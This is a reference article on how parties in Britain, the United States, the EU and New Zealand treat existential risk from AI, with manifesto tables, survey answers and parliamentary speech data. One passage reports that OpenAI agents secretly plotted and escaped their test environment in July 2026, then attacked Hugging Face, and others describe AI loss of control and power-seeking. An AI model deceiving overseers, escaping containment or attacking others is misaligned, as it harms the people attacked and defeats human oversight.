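# How political parties in democracies position themselves on existential risk from advanced technology

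## What counts as a party's position on existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The technologies researchers most often connect with it are advanced artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Parties in democracies shape how governments handle all three through their election programmes, their members' speeches and votes in parliament, and the ministers they appoint if they win. Most parties gave existential risk from AI little attention until mid-2026. Their interest rose sharply in September 2026, after public warnings from people inside the leading AI companies, so any claim about a party's position needs a date.

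### Existential, catastrophic and ordinary harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by scope, or how many people a bad outcome would affect, and by intensity, or how badly it would harm each of them. He treated probability as a third dimension but left it out of the definition. A car theft is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, which means the outcome would destroy all intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify because humanity could recover from it, though Bostrom added that endurable does not mean acceptable.

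In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defined an existential catastrophe solely as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His book of the same name, *The precipice* (Ord, 2020), lists the forms this could take: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers, or a dystopia from which nobody escapes. By Ord's account, the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people of Europe and perhaps one in ten worldwide. That meets one proposed threshold for a global catastrophe, but civilisation did not collapse, and Ord does not count the plague as an existential risk.

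Defining existential risk as the risk of extinction alone would be simpler but too narrow, as Hilary Greaves (2023) explained in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can be the worry. Some outcomes without extinction also seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to rule the whole world permanently. The exact definition remains in dispute, partly because nobody living just after such a takeover could know that it was permanent. Under the wider definition, a politician who warns of a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship is talking about existential risk, even without mentioning extinction.

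Congress defines existential risk more narrowly in the U.S. Code, as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction". The code uses a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Under these definitions, Ord's inescapable dystopia would be a global catastrophic risk at most.

For comparing parties, a catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a very large scale that humanity would survive. Ordinary harms of technology, such as deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs, have a smaller reach, however serious they are for the people affected. A speaker's use of the word "existential" does not show which kind of risk they mean. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* uses "existential threats" for a range of dangers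 from pandemics to climate change, in a passage about global catastrophic risks.

### Why AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens

The case for naming AI as an existential risk rests largely on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Bostrom argued in 2002 that the designers of such a system might give it a badly chosen goal, and that its intellectual advantage might give it the power to pursue that goal against human resistance. In his example, people ask it to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the matter of the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. Researchers now speak of loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in a January 2026 essay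 of AI that seizes power itself, autocratic states that use AI for repression and individuals who use it to create bioweapons, and he called disaster plausible but not inevitable. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* reported that by September 2026 leading American companies had begun using their most advanced models to train new ones. This could push the growth of machine intelligence beyond human control.

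Nuclear weapons are the oldest of the three. Bostrom had in mind an all-out war between the United States and Russia, whose effects on the climate he described as poorly known; he judged that an exchange between India and Pakistan would not be existential. A large war could start quickly. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and the political officer consented. The flotilla commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it, as Ord recounted on the Future of Life Institute podcast. Ord guesses that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war, but Bostrom counts such a war as an existential risk because nobody can be sure of that.

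The concern about pathogens is mainly about engineered ones. Ord argues that all natural risks combined must be lower than about one in a thousand per century, or humans would probably not have survived for 200,000 years. That reasoning does not apply to a designed virus. Bostrom feared one that combined long latency with high virulence and mortality. He pointed to an accident in Australia, where researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice created a modified mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but Bostrom was troubled that the work quickly appeared in the open scientific literature, where anyone planning something similar for smallpox could read it.

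### Whose position it is

A party includes people who can disagree with each other. The party organisation adopts the election programme, called a manifesto in Britain and a platform in the United States. Legislators speak and vote, often with their own constituents or committees in mind. The leader speaks for the party between elections. If the party wins, its ministers run a government, and officials who belong to no party draft much of what that government announces.

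Statements from within one party can differ widely, as Labour in Britain shows. In the *Kickstart economic growth* chapter of its 2024 manifesto, the party promised binding regulation of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. On 9 September 2026 its leader, Prime Minister Andy Burnham, told the House of Commons that AI poses risks to national security but could also help to keep the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks' as Anthropic expert says tech 'could kill all*. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham to ask for a multinational treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. In the statement that LBC printed, a Cabinet Office spokesperson talked about testing models and gathering evidence but mentioned neither a treaty nor binding rules. In the United States that month, Republican President Donald Trump called AI takeover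 a hoax, while John Thune, who leads the party's senators, worked with Democrats on a bill against catastrophic AI risks.

### Position, salience and issue ownership

A party's position is what it says should be done about an issue. Salience is how much attention a party or a voter gives the issue compared with others. Labour's chapter clearly supports binding regulation of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. But the proposal takes up part of one sentence, which also contains a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes, in a chapter that covers topics as varied as potholes, railways, planning and employment law. The chapter gives no indication that frontier AI was a theme of Labour's campaign.

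Issue ownership is a belief among voters that one party handles an issue better than its rivals, so a party cannot establish it through its programme alone. A party may talk about AI constantly and find that voters trust the other side more, or trust neither. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, published in September 2026, forecasts that by 2028 the Republicans will probably favour AI without reserve and the Democrats will be sceptical of it. If that happens, the parties' positions will differ, but it will still take polling to find out whether either party owns the issue.

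### A four-step scale

Texts from different countries and years are hard to compare without a common measure. The scale below was created for this reference to help readers compare them, and neither parties nor political scientists use it.

| Step | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | No mention |
| 1 | Only ordinary benefits and harms |
| 2 | Catastrophic harm, or rules for the most powerful systems |
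| 3 | Extinction or loss of control, with a measure against it |

Labour's 2024 chapter is at step 2. Its support for the AI industry and its ban on deepfakes would by themselves put it at step 1, but it also promises "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which singles out the strongest systems. It goes no higher because Labour named neither extinction nor loss of control. The only stated aim is "safe development and use", which doesn't show whether the drafters feared a rogue superintelligence, a large cyberattack or something milder.

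Other texts are harder to place. Jones's letter comes close to step 3, since the treaty counts as a measure, but he mentioned the end of humanity as one extreme in a debate and did not say that he expected it. A text that mentions extinction but proposes no measure stays at step 2. The scale has no step for a flat denial such as Trump's, which has to be described in words. A party's place on a high step also doesn't show whether it will act.

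### What each kind of evidence can show

Election programmes are the best record of what a party organisation was willing to endorse, but they quickly become outdated. Labour wrote its 2024 manifesto more than two years before the warnings of September 2026, so what the manifesto omits is weak evidence of the party's current view. Programmes also contain promises, and only a party's later conduct can show whether it keeps them.

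Speeches have a known speaker and date, and counting them gives a fair idea of an issue's salience. What prompted a speech also affects what it shows about the speaker's priorities. Burnham spoke about AI on 9 September because Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked him about it, so the exchange is at least as good a guide to Davey's priorities as to Burnham's.

The first thing to check about a bill is who sponsored it. Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, jointly introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Preparedness Act in the US Senate, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Their sponsorship is evidence of what two leading members of one committee wanted, but hardly any evidence of their parties' positions. Votes can also mislead. Congress passed its legal definitions of existential and catastrophic risk in December 2022 as part of the annual defence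 act, which a member could support for reasons unrelated to human extinction. When the leadership keeps a bill off the floor, there is no vote to show where the other members stood.

Campaign money shows what donors think is worth paying for. In the United States, much of it passes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but cannot give to candidates or coordinate with them. A candidate can therefore benefit from an AI company's money without asking for it or changing their views. When a politician votes the way donors want, the donors may have persuaded the politician or picked one who already agreed.

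The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. This measures opinion, but the same people may never think of AI when they vote. Experiments come closer to measuring whether the issue affects votes. Researchers show randomly assigned groups different messages or candidate profiles and compare their answers. Because the groups are random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from what they were shown. But the setting is artificial. Participants read attentively for a few minutes, whereas voters half-hear a message among many others, and an effect can fade long before polling day.

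### Warnings and incidents, 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but leaders from Meta did not. The sentence contained no proposal for reducing the risk.

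Governments took up the subject at a two-day summit that Britain opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed a declaration on frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) begins with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI. It later recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a phrase quoted in ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, and refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* observed that it does not mention AI takeover or the death of every human. Britain's Conservative government and the Democratic administration in the United States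 signed the declaration as governments, not as parties.

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported that the agents had plotted their escape in secret. OpenAI discovered the escape the same month. The harm was a break-in at one company, far below the catastrophic level, but the newspaper treated it as a warning of how soon people might struggle to contain AI systems.

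Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned in September 2026 that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", LBC reported. On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (keeping AI tied to human aims), publicly backed him. Hubinger said he personally believed there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade.

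Over the following weekend Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI models. He warned of losing control of AI systems entirely, but his most concrete forecast was of a catastrophic harm. The Los Angeles Times quoted his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like July's could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call for a slower pace, as did nearly 1,400 other employees of frontier AI companies, by The American Conservative's count. The magazine's writer thought the warnings were too serious to dismiss, but saw good reason to question a company that was about to go public and was making technical claims that few outsiders could check.

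## What parties promise in their election programmes

In their programmes for elections in 2023 and 2024, parties mostly discussed AI in terms of economic growth, public services and workers' rights. Labour in Britain and the Democrats in the United States also singled out the most powerful models. None of the pledges in the table below mentions human extinction or loss of control, so none reaches step 3 on the scale.

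| Country | Election | Party | Nearest wording | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2024 | Labour | "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 2024 | Conservatives | Research into AI's "safe and responsible use" | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 2024 | Liberal Democrats | "common standards for AI risk and impact assessment, testing, monitoring and audit" | 1 |
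| United Kingdom | 2024 | Greens | "precautionary regulatory approach to the harms and risk of AI" | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 2024 | Scottish National Party (SNP) | Open, ethical and transparent use of AI in the public sector | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 2024 | Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) | Stronger regulation to stop AI from undermining democracy | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 2024 | Plaid Cymru | No pledge on AI | 0 |
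| United Kingdom | 2024 | Reform UK | No pledge on AI | 0 |
| United States | 2024 | Democrats | "rigorous standards for extensive testing of powerful AI models" | 2 |
| United States | 2024 | Republicans | "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" | 1 |
| European Union | 2024 | Main European and national parties | Ethics, transparency and human-centric governance | 1 |
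| New Zealand | 2023 | Labour | A "just transition" for workers affected by AI | 1 |
| New Zealand | 2023 | National | A minister to ensure that AI is used "safely and ethically" | 1 |
| New Zealand | 2023 | Greens | Nothing specific to AI in the digital policy | 0 |

Quotation marks show a party's own words, and the other entries are paraphrases. The row for the European Union covers only what many parties had in common, so an individual party may have gone further. The table stops at 2024, so it leaves out the programmes for the 2025 elections in Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, and any for elections in 2026.

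### Rules for the most powerful models

The Labour Party's *Change* (2024) promised a new law for only the few companies at the frontier of AI, and fewer obstacles for most of the industry. The pledge of a new law comes in a passage on innovation, shortly after a complaint that regulators are ill-equipped to deal with new technologies. Labour's main remedy was a Regulatory Innovation Office, which would help regulators update their rules and speed up approvals. On the same page, the party promised to support the AI sector and remove planning barriers to new data centres.

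Labour's manifesto gives no indication of what that law would require, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Key AI commitments of the major UK political parties* (2024). According to *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the party had said elsewhere that it would make the big technology companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and require developers of frontier AI to release their safety data. These statements explain the pledge more fully, but a party can more easily drop a commitment that it left out of its manifesto.

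In its manifesto, Labour called the climate and nature crisis "the greatest long-term global challenge that we face" and gave a chapter to clean energy, the second of the party's missions, but it covered frontier AI in only part of a sentence. After the election, the new government mentioned the most powerful AI in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for the parliamentary session, but announced no AI bill (Leonard, *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'*).

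The Democrats wrote in the platform they approved at their August 2024 convention that AI holds "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The line is quoted in *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024), published by the Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned for binding AI safety laws. The Democrats took credit for the Biden administration's request that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, set standards for testing powerful models before companies release them. They also proposed to invest in the government's AI Safety Institute, which would write guidelines and benchmarks for "evaluating dangerous capabilities".

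The Democratic platform reaches step 2 because it addresses powerful models, but only barely, as companies could ignore the guidelines. The scale records which systems a measure covers, not how strict it is, so Labour's promised law and the Democrats' guidelines share a step. AI was also a small part of the Democratic platform, taking up seven paragraphs of a 92-page document, and Tech Policy Press (2024) observed that technology policy was not a major priority in it.

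### The Republican promise to repeal Biden's order

The Republican Party (2024) devoted two sentences of its 8 July platform to AI, in the chapter on the economy, between cryptocurrency and space travel. In the first, the party promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it said held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In the second, it supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

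Biden had signed the order in October 2023. According to Time (2024), it addressed threats to civil rights, privacy and national security, and placed requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. The Republicans were therefore promising, in a step 1 text, to remove a step 2 rule. Neither of their complaints was about extreme risk. They may have thought such risk was unreal, or that the order did nothing to reduce it, or they may not have thought about it at all. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

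The platform also shows why counting words such as "survival" would be a poor way to find existential risk in party programmes. In the preamble, the Republicans named the open border, the weakened economy, restrictions on energy production, a depleted military and attacks on the justice system as "the core threats to our very survival". They named no technology, and the closest they came to an existential risk was a promise to prevent a third world war.

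### AI as an ordinary policy issue

Britain's Conservatives had more reason than most parties to mention extreme risk in their 2024 manifesto. Seven months earlier, their government had hosted the Bletchley summit and signed a declaration that recognised a potential for catastrophic harm from AI. In the manifesto they took credit for leading global work on AI safety and compared AI with the steam engine and electricity, but their passage on AI named no catastrophic harm. They promised more than £1.5 billion for large computing clusters, along with research into the safe use of AI, without saying how much of the money would go to safety. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also listed a promise to double digital and AI expertise in the civil service, and plans for a Defence Innovation Agency that would work on military AI.

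The Liberal Democrats called AI "one of the most significant challenges we face", according to Withers' *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment*, a law firm's summary of the manifestos. They wanted a single framework for regulating AI across all sectors. They also hoped Britain would join the US-EU Trade and Technology Council and agree common standards there for testing and auditing AI. People who worry about loss of control also want tests and audits, but the Liberal Democrats were addressing AI in general, and their stated aims were mostly privacy, fairness and certainty for users and investors, which leaves them at step 1.

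It is less clear whether the Greens' promise of a "precautionary regulatory approach", quoted in Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024), addresses existential risk. Precaution usually means restricting a technology before anyone has proved it harmful, which would suit a danger from which nobody could recover. But the Greens went on to discuss smaller harms, such as the effects of AI on working conditions, fundamental rights and artists' livelihoods. Mishcon de Reya objected that regulating with only risk in mind could stifle the technology.

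Jason Tucker, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, compared the British manifestos in *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for* (2024). He found no AI pledges from Reform UK or Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalists. The SNP wanted more investment in AI and as much use of it as possible in public services. Tucker noted that only the DUP, a unionist party in Northern Ireland, discussed the dangers of AI to democracy as a whole. A permanent end to democracy could count as an existential risk under the wider definition, but the DUP's example was deepfakes, and it gave no sign of fearing anything permanent.

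AI was no more prominent in the European Parliament election of June 2024. For *New Issue, Old Topics?*, Goldmann and Weissenbach (2025) read the manifestos of the main European parties and of national parties in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland, and interviewed members of the European Parliament. They wanted to know how AI fitted the divide that political scientists call GAL-TAN, between green, alternative and libertarian parties and traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones. Left-leaning parties concentrated on regulation and AI's effects on society, and right-leaning parties on economic opportunities. Both sides broadly accepted that AI should be ethical, transparent and human-centric. Goldmann and Weissenbach concluded that AI had reinforced the old divisions rather than created new ones.

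"Human-centric governance" could cover keeping humans in control of very advanced systems, but the phrase is too general to count as a rule for them. The German Social Democrats (SPD), for example, fitted AI into ideas they already had. Their programme for the European election gave digital policy its own chapter and called for a "digital union", according to HIIG (2024), an internet research institute in Berlin. They presented AI, too, as something Europe should shape in its own way.

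New Zealand's parties had even less to say in 2023, the first election year after the release of ChatGPT. In *Why ignoring the threat of AI puts everyone at risk* (2023), Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, found two mentions of AI in Labour's 74-page manifesto. Labour promised a fair transition for workers who lose out to AI but did not describe it. National wanted a technology minister to keep AI safe and ethical but also gave no details, and the Greens' principles for digital technology did not mention AI specifically. Lensen could not readily find technology policies on the other parties' websites. He also reported that, when asked during the campaign whether AI was a threat to humanity, Labour leader Chris Hipkins answered "potentially", while National leader Christopher Luxon said that there were good and bad parts.

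### The New Zealand questionnaire

A party may have a view on catastrophic risk that its programme leaves out, and asking the party is one way to learn it. Before the 2023 election the Public Health Communication Centre, an independently funded organisation at the University of Otago, sent questions to the five parties in New Zealand's parliament. The questions covered tax, water quality, transport and health equity as well as future risks. *Where do the parties stand?* (Wilson, Broadbent and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the answers on future risks in full.

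They first asked whether the party would favour a law like the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act that the United States passed in 2022, and said such a law could cover climate change, nuclear war and "out-of-control artificial intelligence". They then asked for the party's policies to make the country more resilient to long-term global risks. All five parties replied in June and early July 2023, within weeks of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI.

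| Party | A catastrophic risk act? | Policies on long-term global risks |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | No direct answer; pointed to its work on emissions and infrastructure | Climate law, cleaner industry, infrastructure that can withstand storms and cyberattacks |
| Greens | No plans for one, but would plan long-term for disasters, pandemics and health risks | Climate adaptation, restored floodplains, a defence policy focused on climate and humanitarian work |
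| National | No plans for one | Economic growth, to pay for resilient infrastructure |
| ACT | No direct answer | Stronger infrastructure; "no views" on nuclear war or out-of-control AI |
| Te Pāti Māori | "we would consider this" | Action on wealth inequality and climate change; military neutrality |

No party expressed concern about out-of-control AI, even though the question raised it. This is stronger evidence of neglect than an omission from a manifesto, because the drafters of a manifesto may never have considered the subject. Only ACT, a free-market party, mentioned AI, and it said that it had no view. Wilson and colleagues found this "refreshingly transparent" compared with the parties that avoided the question or answered vaguely.

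Te Pāti Māori, which represents Māori interests, was the most open to an act. It offered to consider one but did not promise to vote for it, and it said it supported attempts to plan for "existential risks". It probably meant something broader than extinction, because the global crises it named in its second answer were wealth inequality and climate change.

The National Party argued that growing the economy was the most important thing New Zealand could do for its resilience. Wilson and colleagues considered this the most simplistic of the five answers. The argument has some force for storms and floods, since a richer country can build stronger bridges and repair them sooner. It is hard to see how growth would help with an engineered pandemic that spread faster than hospitals could treat it, or with an AI system that nobody could switch off.

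The researchers judged that the parties were not concerned enough and did not yet see global catastrophic risks as a separate category that needs systematic planning. They were surprised that only the Greens mentioned pandemics, so soon after Covid-19, and that no party expressed concern about nuclear war while Russia was fighting in Ukraine. In the Public Health Communication Centre's *Will NZ's Next Government Face Up To Future Catastrophic Risks?*, public health professor Nick Wilson said the lack of long-term thinking was very concerning. A blog post that the Centre cited in its overview described the parties' position on catastrophic risk as "nowhere".

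That verdict is a little harsh, because the researchers tied their first question to a particular American law, which made it easy for a party to turn down the law without rejecting its purpose. The Greens did roughly this when they said they had no plans for such an act but would plan for pandemics. Wilson and his colleague Matt Boyd had also campaigned for more long-term planning before they ran the survey, so they were not neutral. They did print every answer in full, and the answers support their main point about AI. They recommended that every party adopt explicit policies on catastrophic risks, and suggested that parties might keep overlooking these risks unless New Zealand set up institutions to look ahead. The country's Productivity Commission had already recommended one such institution, a Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations.

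### Reviews and voter guides

The Center for AI Policy reviewed both American platforms for AI safety, without scoring them. It praised the Democrats' general language but criticised their methods. Apart from a ban on voice impersonations, it found no proposal with an apparent means of enforcement. The Center said that aviation safety does not rely on voluntary guidelines, and argued that each AI company would decide for itself whether to follow them and at least one would always race ahead for profit and fame.

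The Center wanted Congress to pass binding rules for every AI developer, much as Labour had promised binding rules in Britain for the few companies at the frontier. It reasoned that a single reckless company could do the damage even if most were careful, and assumed that neither concern for its reputation nor fear of later legislation would restrain that company.

The Center for AI Policy's *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024) criticised the Republicans for not saying what they meant by "human flourishing", which Trump had not explained in his acceptance speech. It suggested that the phrase might come from the Vatican or from the Chicago School of Economics. These two sources would probably give rather different advice on how far the state should restrain AI companies, so voters can learn very little from the phrase about what a Republican government would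 do.

Tucker wrote for British voters and sorted the parties by whether a reader cared most about regulation, innovation or the public interest. He pointed those who wanted regulation within European and international frameworks to the Greens and the Liberal Democrats, and those who wanted freer innovation to the Conservatives. He did not list extinction among the concerns. He took the variety of pledges as a sign that an "earlier panic around AI" was subsiding, and he welcomed this because he thought the panic had left too little room for debate about the technology's future. He regretted that the manifestos contained no concrete measures against the environmental damage that AI causes. A reader who shares the Center for AI Policy's fears could interpret the same manifestos as a sign of neglect.

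### What programmes leave out, and why

Party members have to agree on a programme, so positions that only some of them hold tend to be left out. By August 2024 four Democratic senators had acknowledged a need for mandatory evaluations of AI by outside experts, according to the Center for AI Policy. Don Beyer, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, had told Time that the end of humanity was worth worrying about even at odds of one in a thousand. But the party as a whole approved a platform with voluntary guidelines. That makes such remarks better evidence of the members' own views than of the party's, though the Center cited them as proof that the party understood the danger.

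Programmes also date quickly. The Democrats finished theirs in July 2024, before Biden withdrew, and then ratified it at the convention where Kamala Harris accepted the nomination. Tucker observed that AI was nearly absent from British party literature at the 2019 election, but that almost every manifesto contained a pledge on it five years later.

Every programme in the table predates the incidents and warnings of 2026, but the British and American ones may not be replaced for some time. American parties normally adopt platforms only in presidential election years, and Britain need not hold another general election until 2029. A leader who changes position on AI before the party's next programme will have to do so in a speech or a bill.

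A zero in the table means that a party said nothing on the subject, not that it opposed action. Reform UK made no AI pledge in 2024, but this does not show that it objected to rules for frontier AI or thought the technology harmless. New Zealand's National Party said it had no plans for an act, which is only slightly more informative because it may still come to support one. Of the parties in the table, only the Republicans promised to remove an existing rule on powerful models, and their platform did not deny that AI could be catastrophic.

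## What legislators say in parliament and in surveys

A party may publish a programme only every five years, but its legislators can speak about AI whenever parliament sits. Until the spring of 2026, legislators discussed AI mostly as an economic matter. Some in Britain and the United States spoke of superintelligence or extinction, often after a campaign group or expert witness had raised the subject with them.

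### AI and work in 33 parliaments

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examines how parties talk about the effects of AI on work. It uses 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. The dataset covers full sittings of the lower house, or of the single house in unicameral parliaments, and excludes procedural remarks. The countries are not a random sample, because their selection depended on whether official records could be split into individual speeches.

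Speeches about AI are rare, and Chueri and Törnberg looked for them in two stages. They first searched in many languages for terms connected with AI, automation and algorithms, which returned 19,411 speeches. They kept this search broad to avoid missing relevant speeches, since they could discard irrelevant ones later. They then used a large language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to classify each speech in its original language by whether it connected AI with work. This left 5,317 speeches, of which 3,076 made the connection directly, for example by mentioning wages or job losses.

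The model also labelled each of these speeches by diagnosis and by response. The diagnosis was that AI threatens work, offers an opportunity, or both. The possible responses were regulation and restriction, enablement and investment, training, and compensation for people who lose out. The researchers did not give the model the speaker's party or their hypotheses. The model matched 97.8 percent of the lead human coder's decisions on relevance in a test of 538 speeches. On 190 speeches picked for their difficulty, it agreed with a second coder 85.8 percent of the time. It was also fairly reliable on the labels in the first test, scoring 0.89 for diagnosis and 0.88 for response, where 1 is perfect.

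Comparing raw percentages could mislead. AI and work came up most in Taiwan and Singapore, so a party family with many speakers there would look unusually interested in the subject. Chueri and Törnberg therefore used a multilevel model. For each party in each country and year, they estimated the probability *p* that a speech had a given feature, such as describing AI as a threat:

logit(*p*) = baseline + year + party family + country + individual party

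The logit is the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The country and individual-party terms account for differences between countries and between individual parties, so the family term reflects what parties in the same family, such as green parties, have in common across countries. The model describes a pattern but cannot show that ideology caused it. Leaving out Taiwan and Singapore did not change the results.

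The share of speeches that mentioned AI or related technologies rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026. Over the same period, the share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Party families differed little in how much attention they gave AI and work, but much more in what they said about it. Liberals gave it the most attention and greens and the radical left the least, though the margins of error overlapped.

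| Party family | AI as a threat to work | AI as an opportunity | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% of speeches | Under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often than opportunity | Less often than threat | Even split between regulation and enablement |
| Social democrats | About as often as opportunity | About as often as threat | Enablement and investment |
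| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats, radical right | About a third | About 80–86% | Enablement and investment |

These are shares of the speeches with a clear diagnosis, and they can add up to more than 100 percent because one speech can contain both diagnoses. The radical right's place in the bottom row is unexpected because earlier research had linked exposure to automation with votes for radical-right parties, which gives those parties a reason to present AI as a danger to workers. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the radical right instead fits AI into its existing language about national strength and the danger of falling behind, which makes rapid adoption seem like the answer.

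Governing parties were also somewhat more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity, after the researchers controlled for party family, country and year. Across all parties, enablement and investment made up 55.2 percent of the responses and compensation only 2.3 percent. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, complained of a similar gap in the Senate on 25 February 2026. According to the Congressional Record, he asked how people would feed their families if AI took their jobs, and said he was not aware of anyone in Congress discussing the issue seriously.

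These figures show how parties fit a new technology into their existing arguments, but not what they think about extinction. Even "threat" is a poor measure of fear of AI. Just over half of the threat content was about lost jobs and income, but about 15 percent was about falling behind in the AI economy, which is a reason to build more AI. The largest topic under regulation was copyright and the protection of creative work. A radical-left party that wants to restrict AI in the workplace might take human extinction seriously, or might think that talk of it distracts from what employers are doing now.

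The study would also miss much of the debate about extreme risk. It leaves out committee hearings and upper houses such as the Senate and the House of Lords, and it ends five months before the warnings of September 2026. The 14,094 speeches the model set aside may include some about superintelligence. Chueri and Törnberg plan to publish their data, which would let others check.

### Talk of superintelligence and extinction

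As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a count of how often members of Congress or the British Parliament say "superintelligence", "extinction" or "loss of control", either overall or by party. The same may be true of the European Parliament and other chambers. The nearest figure is for AI in general. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 in 2023. Chueri and Törnberg found several thousand speeches on AI a year in fewer than half as many countries, so the two counts must use different units.

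Members of the House of Lords, which Chueri and Törnberg did not cover, raised superintelligence at least four times in under four weeks in early 2026. On 8 January Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a debate by calling the arrival of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that reproduces Hansard, the official record. On 22 January another peer asked a minister about superintelligence "which experts warn could lead to the extinction of humans", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. A week later Lord Hunt, from Labour, opened a second debate, on an international moratorium. On 3 February Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, asked when the government expected superintelligence.

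Fairfax and Hunt both thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, for its support. Fortune (2026) described Berger as leading the group's campaign in Parliament. In the Commons, the MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), though much of that debate was about ordinary harms. A count of the word "superintelligence" in Hansard would therefore partly measure how much these groups had campaigned.

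Government replies were more guarded. Lord Leong told Berger that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, which would significantly affect the economy and national security. In a written answer in March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said that many experts took seriously the possibility of losing control of advanced AI.

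ControlAI also asks legislators to sign a statement that cites the 2023 warning about extinction by scientists and company heads, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. This is close to step 3 on the four-step scale, although signatories endorse the extinction warning only indirectly. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza) reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, which means that about one MP in fourteen had signed. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in mid-September more than 70 MPs and peers went further and asked the prime minister to support a ban on superintelligence.

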